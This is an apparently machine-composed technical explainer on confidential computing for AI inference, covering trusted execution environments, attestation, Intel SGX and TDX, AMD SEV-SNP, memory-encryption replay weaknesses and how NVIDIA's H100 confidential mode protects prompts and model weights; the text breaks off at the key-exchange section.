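# From confidential computing to confidential AI: what hardware protection of data in use covers

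## Data in use and trusted execution environments

Confidential computing is a way of running programs so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter the data they process. Circuits in the processor isolate the program from everything else on the machine, and the processor can give a remote customer evidence that this isolation is in force. Shweta Shinde's 2025 keynote, *Lessons from a Decade of Confidential Computing*, dates the field from 2015, when Intel released a protected mode for its CPUs. NVIDIA released a confidential mode in 2023 for the H100, one of the GPUs (graphics processing units) that run large AI models. The technique matters most when one party owns the data and another owns the machine, and a chatbot on a cloud server is now a standard example.

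### One prompt on a rented server

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's record into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The company behind the chatbot owns the model but rents its servers from a cloud company. The prompt leaves the doctor's computer over an encrypted connection, so anyone tapping the line gets only scrambled data, though a little information still escapes. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, lists an attack that reads encrypted answers from the lengths of the data packets.

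The encryption ends at the server. Software there decrypts the prompt and places it in the CPU's main memory as plain text, because it has to check the request, cut the text into tokens (word fragments) and put it in a queue. The prompt can then be read by the chatbot company's serving software, the operating system underneath, and the software that divides the physical machine among several customers. An administrator at the cloud company with rights over the operating system or the machine-sharing software can copy the prompt, as can an intruder who has stolen those rights. A technician in the data centre could also read it by attaching equipment to the memory. *Security Model*, published by Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, says that without special protection the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

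Next the prompt crosses to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-in cards. On an ordinary server it crosses in plain text, and whoever controls the machine or taps the link can record it. The model is also exposed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, cites earlier experiments that reconstructed neural networks by monitoring traffic on the memory and PCIe connections.

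GPU memory holds the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. It also holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. All of this has to be unencrypted while the GPU works on it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a privileged party can read it, for example through debugging functions such as memory dumps. The answer returns by the same route, and the same parties can read it at the same places.

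### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Data at rest sits in storage, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use is held in memory, caches or registers (the processor's small internal stores) while a program works on it. Encryption has protected data at rest and in transit for years. Microsoft, for instance, encrypts both in its Azure cloud.

Data in use, the third state, is hard to protect in the same way. Running a model means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an ordinary processor can multiply two numbers only if it has their actual values. The server therefore has to decrypt the data, which leaves it exposed on a machine that somebody else runs. Stronger encryption of the disk or the network connection does not prevent this exposure.

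A translator in a rented office is in much the same position. Customers send letters in sealed envelopes, and the translator locks them in a cabinet overnight. But to translate a letter, the translator has to open it and lay it on the desk, and the landlord has every key to the building.

The host is the machine's own software outside the protected area: the firmware (built-in code that starts and controls the hardware), the operating system and the hypervisor. The hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and keeps them apart. In the building analogy, the host is the staff, and the hypervisor is the manager who allots the offices and carries the master key.

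A trusted execution environment, or TEE, runs a workload that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, and the hardware can prove this isolation to outsiders. Even the operating system and hypervisor can't read the memory inside a TEE, though they still allocate its resources and can shut it down. The first TEEs on Intel servers held one part of a program, and newer ones hold a whole virtual machine.

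A TEE helps a remote customer only if the customer can find out what is running inside it. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code or settings loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short number that changes if anything in the original changes, so it can be used to identify the code. Attestation is a signed report of such measurements, which lets the customer judge what is running, and on what hardware, before sending any data.

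A processor's certificate is only as trustworthy as its root of trust, the key and first code built into the chip, on which every later check depends. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A smaller TCB is safer because a flaw in any one component can be enough to let an attacker in.

### The consortium's definition

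The standard definition of confidential computing comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers. The group's 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, defines it as "the protection of data in use" through computation in a TEE that is both "hardware-based" and "attested".

The definition requires a TEE to be "hardware-based", with a root of trust that is not only software, because an attacker can get around any layer of a system by breaking the layer beneath it. The TEE must also be "attested", which means that someone outside it can check it. The definition does not require encryption, although most products use it. Nor does it limit TEEs to CPUs or clouds, so a GPU or a network card can contain one.

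The consortium expects a TEE to provide "a level of assurance" of three properties. Outsiders cannot view the data in use (data confidentiality), cannot add, remove or change that data (data integrity), and cannot add, remove or change the code (code integrity). Outsiders include other programs, the host operating system and hypervisor, administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access to the hardware. Code integrity also helps keep data secret, because an attacker who could replace the chatbot's serving program with one that copies every prompt to a file would not need to break into memory.

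In *Confidential Computing*, a survey of the field, Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues name one party the customer still has to trust, the hardware manufacturer. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts at least two, the manufacturer and whoever is responsible for the code inside the TEE. The second count is the better guide for AI services, because the hardware keeps outsiders away from the doctor's prompt but does not stop the program inside the TEE from writing the prompt to a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise conclude that a user who cannot audit the program must trust the model's owner completely.

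### The parties and the attacker

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to a typical AI service. The user wants to hide prompts and answers, and the model owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture, meaning the layout of the model's calculations. The operator, which runs the machine and has physical access to it, wants to assure both that it cannot see this information. *Primary Roles*, part of NVIDIA's guide to building such systems, has a similar list and adds the supplier of the software that handles attestation and releases keys.

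Neither list includes the hardware vendor, which designs the chip, signs its firmware and certifies its keys. It belongs here as the fourth party because the other three rely on it for every guarantee they give one another.

One company can fill several roles, and who needs protection from whom depends on how the roles are divided. When a provider runs its own model on its own machines, the user is at risk. When a bank installs another company's model in its own data centre, the bank is both user and operator, and the model owner is most at risk. This second case matters a good deal to AI developers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of model weights first among its reasons for adopting the technology.

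Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider.

The basic threat model in confidential computing assumes an attacker who controls all the host software. Gu and colleagues include the start-up firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices. If the system has a GPU, the attacker may also watch and alter the traffic on the link to it, load different firmware onto it or hand it from one virtual machine to another. These assumptions apply even if the cloud company is honest, because an outsider who breaks into the host gains the same powers as a corrupt administrator. A design that withstands one should therefore withstand the other. Confidential computing does not guarantee that a service will stay available,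 so the attacker can still switch the machine off. It is also not designed to stop the most elaborate physical attacks.

### What confidential AI adds

A TEE on the CPU alone would protect the doctor's prompt only until the computation moves to the GPU. The weights, the intermediate results and the KV cache are then exposed, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents. Confidential AI, which addresses this, means training or running AI models with the data, and often the weights, inside TEEs that include the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does most of the arithmetic).

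With such a system, the doctor's software first checks the attestation and sends nothing if the measurements are wrong. The encrypted connection ends inside the TEE on the CPU, and the hardware encrypts the TEE's main memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. To send the prompt to the GPU, software in the TEE encrypts it again and puts it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary shared memory that the GPU can read. The host can read only ciphertext from the buffer and the link to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the prompt on arrival.

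The weights can be protected in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a scheme in which the model owner ships the model encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to a program with a valid attestation.

Sources disagree about whether data stays encrypted at the prompt's last stop, GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that it does. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on the theft of model weights, says more specifically that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls who may read GPU memory but leaves the contents in plain text, because encrypting them would slow every access too much. The second account is probably correct, since it fits the finding of Gu and colleagues that the GPU needs plain text in its memory to work at all. If so, the prompt is safe in GPU memory as long as the access rules hold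 and nobody taps the memory inside the chip package.

### Protection without a trusted chip

Two cryptographic methods protect data in use without relying on any chip maker, but they need far more computation than TEEs. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers while they remain encrypted, and only the user can decrypt the result. In multiparty computation, the user splits the data into random-looking shares for two or more servers, which compute on them jointly and learn nothing unless they pool their shares. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fastest homomorphic results so far. It takes 94.5 seconds on one H100, or 25.3 seconds on eight, to process a prompt of 128 private tokens with Llama-3-8B, a small model of 8 billion parameters. An unprotected H100 needs a fraction of a second. Generating the answer is even slower. *ROSETTA* (2026), another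 homomorphic system, needs 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per token on a GPU, so an answer of 200 tokens would take more than four hours even at the fastest rate. Multiparty computation is faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) processes 64 tokens with a model of the same size in 10.6 seconds, but it also needs 160 gigabytes of key material that the servers can use only once. For TEEs, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on well-configured NVIDIA B200 GPUs, though both work for a company that sells confidential computing.

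The cryptographic methods have assumptions of their own. Homomorphic encryption by itself does not show that the server ran the right calculation, as the Confidential Computing Consortium notes, whereas a TEE protects the code as well as the data. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes another homomorphic system for Llama-3-8B, assumes that the server follows the protocol. The system leaves the model's weights on the server in plain text, so it does not protect a model owner who distrusts the operator. The method of Ma and colleagues fails if the two servers collude.

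Speeds are improving quickly. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on the same type of GPU that You and colleagues used in November. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At that size, the TEE is the only one of the three methods fast enough for an everyday service.

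## How processors came to protect enclaves and then whole virtual machines

In 1978, Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed computing on data without decrypting it, an idea that predates the TEE. *Confidential Computing's Recent Past, Emerging Present and Long Lasting Future* (Kimmich, 2025) starts the history of confidential computing with their work. Craig Gentry achieved the breakthrough in 2009 with fully homomorphic encryption. Chip makers instead protected the decrypted data, and in about 20 years they expanded that protection from a few keys to a whole virtual machine.

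### Before SGX

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip that stores keys and keeps a record of the software a computer starts. It can report this record to an outsider, which makes it a precursor to attestation. But it does not run the customer's program or protect the program's memory, so an administrator can still read data in use on a machine with a working TPM.

Arm TrustZone goes further by dividing the processor into a normal world and a secure world, whose memory the normal operating system cannot read. A phone can check fingerprints in the secure world, for example. But a device has only one secure world, and the manufacturer generally decides what runs in it, so TrustZone was of little use to someone who wanted to rent protected space on another party's server. Shinde dates TPMs and TrustZone to the mid-2000s and counts TrustZone as the first generation of TEEs.

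### Inside an SGX enclave

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let any application set up its own enclave, a TEE that protects one part of the application. Intel described the design in 2013 and sold the first processors with it in 2015, according to *CCX* (2026), a paper on running SGX programs on Arm chips.

Take a password manager that has to hide its master key from everything else on the computer. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, outlines how SGX loads and runs such a program:

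1. The developer splits the program in two. The code that handles the master key goes into the enclave, and the windows, menus and network code stay outside. Intel's development kit has a small language for declaring which parts belong inside.
2. When the computer starts, the processor reserves a region of main memory for enclaves, 128 MB by default. It generates random keys for the region, and these never leave the chip.
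3. Special processor instructions copy the enclave's code and data into the region and lock them there piece by piece. Along the way they compute the enclave's measurement.
4. The outer program calls a function in the enclave, and the processor switches into a special mode. Software outside the enclave, including the operating system, cannot read the enclave's memory.
5. Anyone can read the program file, so the file cannot contain secrets. The enclave first proves its identity to the owner of the secret through attestation, and the owner then sends the secret over an encrypted channel.
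6. To keep the secret after a shutdown, the enclave encrypts it with a key that depends on both the machine and the enclave's identity, and stores the result on the ordinary disk.

The encryption protects data only once it leaves the processor chip. Inside the chip, the caches hold data unencrypted, and access rules keep other software away from it. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so only the access rules separate one enclave from another.

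### The tree of counters

SGX was originally designed to protect against an attacker who could read and change anything in main memory, including someone with equipment attached to the memory modules. Encryption stops this attacker from reading the contents. To catch changes, the processor also stores an authentication code for each 64-byte line of memory, a short number that only the holder of a secret key can compute. If the attacker alters the line, the code no longer matches.

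An attacker can still replace the contents of memory with an older copy. Suppose an enclave counts wrong password guesses and locks after ten. While the count is zero, an attacker records the line of memory that holds it and the line's authentication code, then makes nine wrong guesses and restores both. The old code matches the old line because the processor produced both, so the attacker can keep guessing. Preventing this requires freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written.

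Gueron's design uses counters to provide freshness. Each line has a version number that changes at every write, and the authentication code covers the line's contents, address and version number. The version numbers also sit in main memory, so the attacker could restore an old one along with the old contents and code. The processor therefore groups the version numbers in eights and protects each group with another code and a higher-level counter, which also changes at every write. Further levels of counters protect those counters, and the top level, which takes up only 4 KB, sits on the processor chip, out of the attacker's reach.

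If the attacker now restores the old line, its code and its version number, the mismatch appears one level up. Restoring that level too moves the mismatch up again, until the mismatch reaches the chip. The processor stops all memory traffic at the first mismatch, and the machine hangs until someone restarts it with new keys. Gueron calculates that a blind forgery succeeds once in 2^56 attempts. At one attempt per millisecond, that would take about two million years.

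Freshness also protects the measurement. Without it, an attacker could let the processor load and measure the genuine enclave, then overwrite its memory with contents recorded from a forged one. The processor would still report the genuine enclave's identity.

The tree and its codes take up a quarter of the region, so a 128 MB region leaves 96 MB for enclaves. Reading one line can take six accesses to main memory instead of one, although a small cache of counters can cut this to two. Gueron ran a Go-playing program inside an enclave on ten input files and measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, averaging 5.5%. These figures are favourable because the enclave fitted entirely into the protected region.

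### Why developers found enclaves hard to use

Splitting a program is laborious because the developer has to find every function that touches a secret, move it into the enclave with everything it depends on, and define each call that crosses the boundary. Code in an enclave cannot call the operating system directly, so even reading a file requires leaving the enclave and relying on untrusted software. One consequence Shinde lists is the "Iago attack", in which a hostile operating system returns a false answer designed to make the enclave's own code undermine its security.

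Some researchers avoided splitting an application by putting all of it into the enclave, together with a small operating system to serve it. That made porting easier but used far more memory. Johnson and colleagues write that this practice challenged the view at Intel that applications would need only small amounts of protected memory.

The usable 96 MB was enough for a key store but too small for most of what a cloud customer would want to run. A larger enclave has to swap pages in and out of the region, with encryption and checks each time. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 16 GB, about 160 times the space available. Intel later dropped SGX from its PC processors, starting with the 11th generation, but kept it on servers.

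### A name and a consortium

Microsoft probably coined the term "confidential computing". Shinde credits its Azure cloud division and lists the coinage under 2015. Microsoft announced the product on 14 September 2017 in *Introducing Azure confidential computing* (2017), which Mackie (2017), in *Microsoft Previews New Azure Security Services*, attributes to Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich. The two dates may not conflict, because eWeek's *Microsoft Unveils Azure Confidential Computing for Secure Cloud Data Processing* reports that development took four years, so people inside the company could have used the phrase by 2015.

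Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing*, a follow-up to the announcement, describes two kinds of TEE for its cloud: SGX enclaves and Virtualization Based Security, which relies on the hypervisor for isolation. The second would probably not meet the consortium's later definition, which requires a root of trust in hardware.

According to Kimmich, the Linux Foundation established the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019 to promote standards and cooperation. By then the field needed common terms, because Intel's enclaves protected part of a program while AMD's processors protected a whole virtual machine.

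### One key per virtual machine

Cloud customers already rented virtual machines, so the virtual machine was a natural unit to protect. A confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM, is a TEE that holds an entire virtual machine, including its operating system and all its applications. Customers can move existing software into it without splitting or rewriting it.

AMD began with a simpler feature that encrypts main memory under a single key for the whole computer. This helps against a thief who removes a memory module but not against hostile software on the host, because the hardware decrypts the data for any software allowed to read it. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which AMD announced in 2016, gives each virtual machine its own key. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates the first server processors with SEV to 2017.

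*AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes how AMD processors manage the keys that encrypt virtual machines' memory. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random key for each new virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit through which all traffic to main memory passes. Every memory request from a virtual machine carries that machine's identification number. The memory controller uses the number to look up the key, then encrypts data being written to memory and decrypts data being read from it.

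The controller can typically hold only a few hundred keys, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). To run more confidential VMs than that, the hypervisor has to suspend one and clear the caches before it activates another.

The first version of SEV did not encrypt a virtual machine's registers. Each time the virtual machine handed control to the hypervisor, which happens many times a second, the processor saved the register contents in plain text where the hypervisor could read them. AMD's next version, SEV-ES, encrypts them. Even so, AMD (2020) describes the hypervisor in both versions as "benign but vulnerable", because the company was guarding against bugs in the hypervisor and did not yet assume that it would actively attack.

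Some attacks on SEV came from this gap. Bertani and colleagues describe one called Crossline, in which a malicious virtual machine takes on the victim's identification number and the hardware decrypts some of the victim's memory for it before it crashes. The attack undermines Kaplan and colleagues' argument that it does not matter if the hypervisor assigns a virtual machine the wrong number, since the wrong key turns the first instruction into junk and causes a crash. Encrypting the registers made the attack harder, and AMD's next design stopped it.

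A confidential VM also has a larger trusted computing base than an enclave, since it usually contains a Linux kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can expose the customer's data. Kaplan and colleagues cite the Linux kernel's size, nearly 22 million lines of code, as a reason not to trust the host's software, but the same concern applies to a Linux kernel inside the VM.

### Who owns each page of memory

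Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor maps the virtual machine's addresses to physical memory, so it can swap pages or restore old ciphertext without knowing the key. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), on the market since 2021, prevents this by controlling memory ownership.

SEV-SNP keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. The entry records who owns the page, the address where it belongs in the owner's memory, and whether the owner has accepted it. The processor lets only the owner write to the page, so the hypervisor cannot replace its contents with an old copy.

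The hypervisor assigns a new memory page to the virtual machine, and the processor marks the page as not yet accepted. The virtual machine then accepts it with a special instruction, which the hypervisor cannot issue on its behalf. Any later change to the assignment clears the acceptance.

Suppose a confidential VM stores a patient's record at its own page 7, which the hypervisor has placed on real page 100. To make the VM read something else there, the hypervisor assigns real page 200 to the VM as page 7 and changes the address map. At the next read, the processor checks the table entry for real page 200. The owner and address are correct, but the entry is not marked as accepted, so the processor raises an error. Because the VM had already accepted page 7, the error must mean that the hypervisor has exchanged the real page. Asad and colleagues stress that the VM should then shut down or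 enter a safe state. If it accepted page 7 again, the hypervisor could switch between the two real pages at will.

The table takes up only 4 GB for 1 TB of memory, or 0.4%, while the counters and codes of client SGX take up a quarter of the region they protect.

### Intel TDX and Arm CCA

Intel's design for confidential VMs is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Bertani and colleagues report that Microsoft offers it on fourth-generation Xeon servers. TDX relies more on software than AMD's design, which uses a second processor and a table. Intel's TDX Module runs on the main processor in a mode that the hypervisor cannot inspect. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that a loader signed by Intel copies the module into reserved memory and verifies its hash.

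For each new virtual machine, the hypervisor picks a key number and the TDX module loads a secret key under it. Only the module and that virtual machine can read or write the memory that uses this key, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The top bits of the memory address hold the key number. Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on memory protection that the processor reserves these bits outside the protected mode, so the hypervisor cannot form a valid address that uses a confidential virtual machine's key.

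Intel's hardware also keeps an ownership bit for each 64-byte line of memory, which shows whether protected software wrote it. A hypervisor that reads a protected line gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. It can still overwrite the line, but this clears the bit, and the virtual machine gets an error when it next reads the line. AMD's hardware blocks the hypervisor's write instead. Both methods prevent the virtual machine from continuing with false data.

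Arm introduced its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in 2021 with the Armv9-A generation of processor designs, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes how CCA hosts whole virtual machines in protected areas that Arm calls Realms. Arm licenses its designs to companies that build their own chips. Bertani and colleagues list CCA's defences against replayed, corrupted and remapped memory as dependent on the implementation, so a customer has to find out which of them a particular chip provides.

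Enclaves are still used. *CCX* rebuilds them on top of CCA so that existing SGX programs can run on Arm processors. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists a database service with enclaves among Azure's products, next to virtual desktops and containers that run on confidential VMs.

### What the servers gave up

The tree of counters was an obstacle when Intel moved SGX from PCs to large servers, because each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight but also adds an access to main memory. Scaling up Gueron's figures suggests that a 1 TB region would need four more levels and twice the storage on the chip. The tree and its codes would take up about 256 GB, and a single read could require ten memory accesses.

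Johnson and colleagues at Intel explain that the company removed the tree. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that the aim was to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Gueron's 2016 design stopped at 256 MB, so the 512 MB figure presumably refers to later PC chips. The limit rose by a factor of at least 2,000 from either figure.

Intel replaced the tree with lower-overhead checks. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and the processor uses one of them to mark each line that an enclave has written. Ordinary software that reads a marked line gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads an unmarked line in its own memory, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. At start-up, firmware checks that no two addresses in the protected region map to the same memory location, because a second address would let hostile software bypass the access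 rules.

These checks protect against software attacks but not against someone who tampers with the memory modules or the wires, because that person can change the contents and the marker bit together. Some Intel servers can add a short authentication code to every line, which catches many physical changes but not an old line put back with its old code. The table combines the assessments of Johnson and colleagues and of Intel.

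| Protection | Client SGX | Server SGX and TDX | Server SGX and TDX with authentication codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, integrity and freshness against software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy against physical attack | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity against physical attack | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness against physical attack | Yes | No | No |

AMD made much the same choice. According to its 2020 paper, SEV-SNP guarantees that a virtual machine always reads the value it last wrote, but does not cover attacks on the memory connection while the machine is running. The page table enforces this guarantee against the hypervisor but does not stop someone who attaches a probe to that connection.

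Customers who mainly fear intruders and remote administrators lost little protection in this trade-off and gained room for real applications, but those who distrust the operator itself lost much more, because the operator has physical access to the machine.

### Why the same value gives the same ciphertext

The table lists secrecy against physical attack as only partial because of the encryption method. Intel's servers use AES-XTS, and so do AMD's from the fourth EPYC generation on. The third generation uses a close relative, XEX. Both encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes:

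C = E_K1(P xor T) xor T

P is the plain text and C the ciphertext. E_K1 is the standard cipher AES with the secret key K1. "Xor" compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The tweak, T, comes from encrypting the block's physical address with a second key, so it differs for each address. If an attacker copies a block to another address, it therefore decrypts to junk, and equal values at different addresses have different ciphertexts.

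But nothing in the formula changes with time. The example below shrinks the blocks to four bits. The tweak is 0011 at address A and 1000 at address B, and the cipher turns 0101 into 1100, 0100 into 1001 and 1110 into 0001.

| Write | Address | P | P xor T | After the cipher | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0110 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 |
| 2 | A | 0111 | 0100 | 1001 | 1010 |
| 3 | A | 0110 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 |
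| 4 | B | 0110 | 1110 | 0001 | 1001 |

The first and third writes put the same value at the same address and produce the same ciphertext, 1111. Someone watching the memory can tell, without knowing any key, that the value changed and then changed back. If the block can hold only a few values, such as yes and no, the watcher can build a dictionary by observing the ciphertext when the value is known. Someone who can also write to the memory can put 1111 back after the second write. The processor will decrypt it to the old value, 0110, without detecting the replay, because the memory no longer has freshness protection.

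Client SGX avoided both problems by feeding the version number into the encryption:

C = P xor E_K(address, version)

The version number is different at the third write, so the ciphertext is too. A server that doesn't store version numbers has no comparable value to use in the encryption.

AMD acknowledges the repetition in its guidance for programmers, and Intel calls the method a "codebook". Software can disguise a value by mixing in fresh random bits at every write, but this takes extra storage. Both companies have also hidden the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Intel does this with its fixed pattern, and recent AMD processors do it with a feature called ciphertext hiding, which the platform has to enable. Neither measure protects data on the wires to the memory modules, where researchers have exploited the repetition to extract secret keys.

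### Why devices need a staging buffer

Network cards, disks and GPUs normally read and write main memory directly, without involving the processor cores, but they cannot access a confidential VM's private memory this way. The memory controller chooses the encryption key by the number of the VM making the request, and an ordinary device does not belong to any VM, so its requests do not use the VM's key. On SEV-SNP, the circuit that handles requests from devices also checks the table of page owners and blocks access to private pages. Without this check, the hypervisor, which controls the devices, could use a network card to tamper with the VM's memory.

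The virtual machine therefore needs a staging buffer, which AMD's documents call a bounce buffer. It creates one by changing a single bit in its own address tables to mark the pages as shared. To send a summary back to the doctor, the virtual machine encrypts the text for the network connection, copies the ciphertext into the buffer and gives the network card its location. Incoming data arrives in the buffer, and the virtual machine copies it into private memory before decrypting it. Kaplan and colleagues note that Linux already had a mechanism for such copying, so applications need no changes.

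The virtual machine's memory key does not encrypt the buffer, so the hypervisor can read and alter its contents. The virtual machine has to protect the data itself, for example with HTTPS for network traffic and full-disk encryption for storage. Each transfer also requires an extra copy of the data. Some recent AMD processors can avoid this copy by admitting a device into the virtual machine's protected area, if the device supports it.

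Staging buffers suit disks and network cards, which only pass data along and never need to decrypt it. A GPU has to compute on the data, but an ordinary GPU has no key to decrypt what is in the buffer. The virtual machine would therefore have to leave the prompt there in plain text, where the hypervisor could read it.

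## How a GPU is brought inside the protected boundary

A confidential VM can run a language model entirely on the CPU, so the prompt never leaves protected memory, but this is much slower than using a GPU. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) said that GPUs were 10 to 50 times as fast as the confidential CPUs of the time for training and running models. An answer that takes ten seconds on a GPU would therefore take between 100 seconds and more than eight minutes on a CPU. Both companies had a product to promote, but Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, cite a similar factor of 10 to 30 for training neural networks on ordinary machines.

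A GPU is faster but needs unencrypted data in its own memory, which the CPU's encryption doesn't cover, and the data travels there over a PCIe link that the host can tap. The host can also access the GPU directly. Every PCIe device exposes its control registers and memory to the computer as address ranges called BARs, after the base address registers that define them. Host software can read and write these addresses even when the hypervisor has assigned the whole GPU to one virtual machine. On an ordinary server, an administrator could therefore copy the doctor's prompt out of GPU memory without special equipment.

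### Graviton and HIX

Researchers worked on this problem for several years before a product existed. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed changing the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver. All requests for GPU memory would go through this unit, so a hostile driver could not give one customer's memory to another. The CPU, the GPU's cores and its memory controller would not need to change. The researchers emulated the new hardware features on ordinary NVIDIA cards and measured an overhead of 17 to 33%, mostly from encrypting traffic to and from the GPU.

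*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (2019) proposed HIX, a design that changes the CPU side and leaves the GPU unmodified. HIX moves the parts of the driver that control the GPU into an SGX enclave. New processor instructions stop the operating system from redirecting the addresses that lead to the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that HIX does not protect against someone who attaches equipment to the PCIe link or the GPU's memory.

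Both designs needed new hardware that only a chip maker could put into production. NVIDIA began with a partial version for the A100, the H100's predecessor, and Microsoft offered it as a limited preview in spring 2022. This version ran with a virtual machine that relied on a TPM, so the customer's data was still readable in the server's main memory. With the H100, NVIDIA required a confidential VM on the CPU and extended that VM's protection to the GPU.

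### Starting the GPU

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the H100's protection works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments. Four kinds of unit inside the GPU perform most of its security functions.

| Unit | Main task in confidential mode | Keys shared with the confidential VM |
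|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware | 0 |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the driver | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands and wipes memory | 6 |
| Copy engines | Move data, encrypting or decrypting it on the way | 32 |

The host switches confidential mode on, even though the design treats the host as an attacker. It writes a setting to a small memory chip on the GPU card and then resets the GPU, because the mode cannot change while the GPU is running. A malicious host could leave the mode off, or choose a developer mode that exposes the GPU's performance counters. The GPU's attestation report records the mode, so the customer can detect either setting and withhold the data.

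After the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes its memory and internal state, including any old keys. It then sets up the firewalls before opening the PCIe link. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the host's address ranges stay completely blocked until the wiping is finished, so the host cannot read what the previous customer left behind.

An attacker who controls the host can also try to load altered firmware onto the GPU. Secure boot prevents this with a chain of signature checks. On some boards, a separate security chip checks the FSP's firmware first, and code built permanently into the FSP checks it as well. The FSP then verifies the first piece of the GSP's firmware, and that piece verifies the rest. SEC2 starts last, according to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite.

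The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which runs in the confidential VM and places the firmware in unprotected memory for the GPU to fetch. The host could overwrite it there, but the FSP copies the first piece of firmware before checking its signature. If the host changes that piece before it is copied, the signature won't match, and later changes don't affect the copy.

A valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but old firmware with a known security hole also has a valid signature. The customer still needs the attestation report, which identifies the firmware version.

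### Blocking the host's access

The firewall on the PCIe side, which NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler, hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. A few remain visible so the operator can manage and reset the card.

Servers also have a small management computer with its own network connection, which technicians can use to inspect and update the hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that confidential mode limits this computer's access to anonymous information about the GPU's health. It also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing.

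Most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region", which the host cannot read or write. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives 90% as an example, which would be 72 GB on an H100 with 80 GB. The host can still access the rest, which holds encrypted material such as commands waiting for the GPU.

Once the GPU's arithmetic units use the protected region, they cannot read or write anything outside it, and any attempt causes a memory fault. This prevents a faulty or malicious GPU program from copying the prompt into unprotected memory, where the host could read it. The copy engines can move data out of the region, but their hardware encrypts it first.

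### Agreeing on keys

The confidential VM and the GPU share no secret at the start, and the host carries every message between them. They create a shared secret with a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, as part of an industry protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model).

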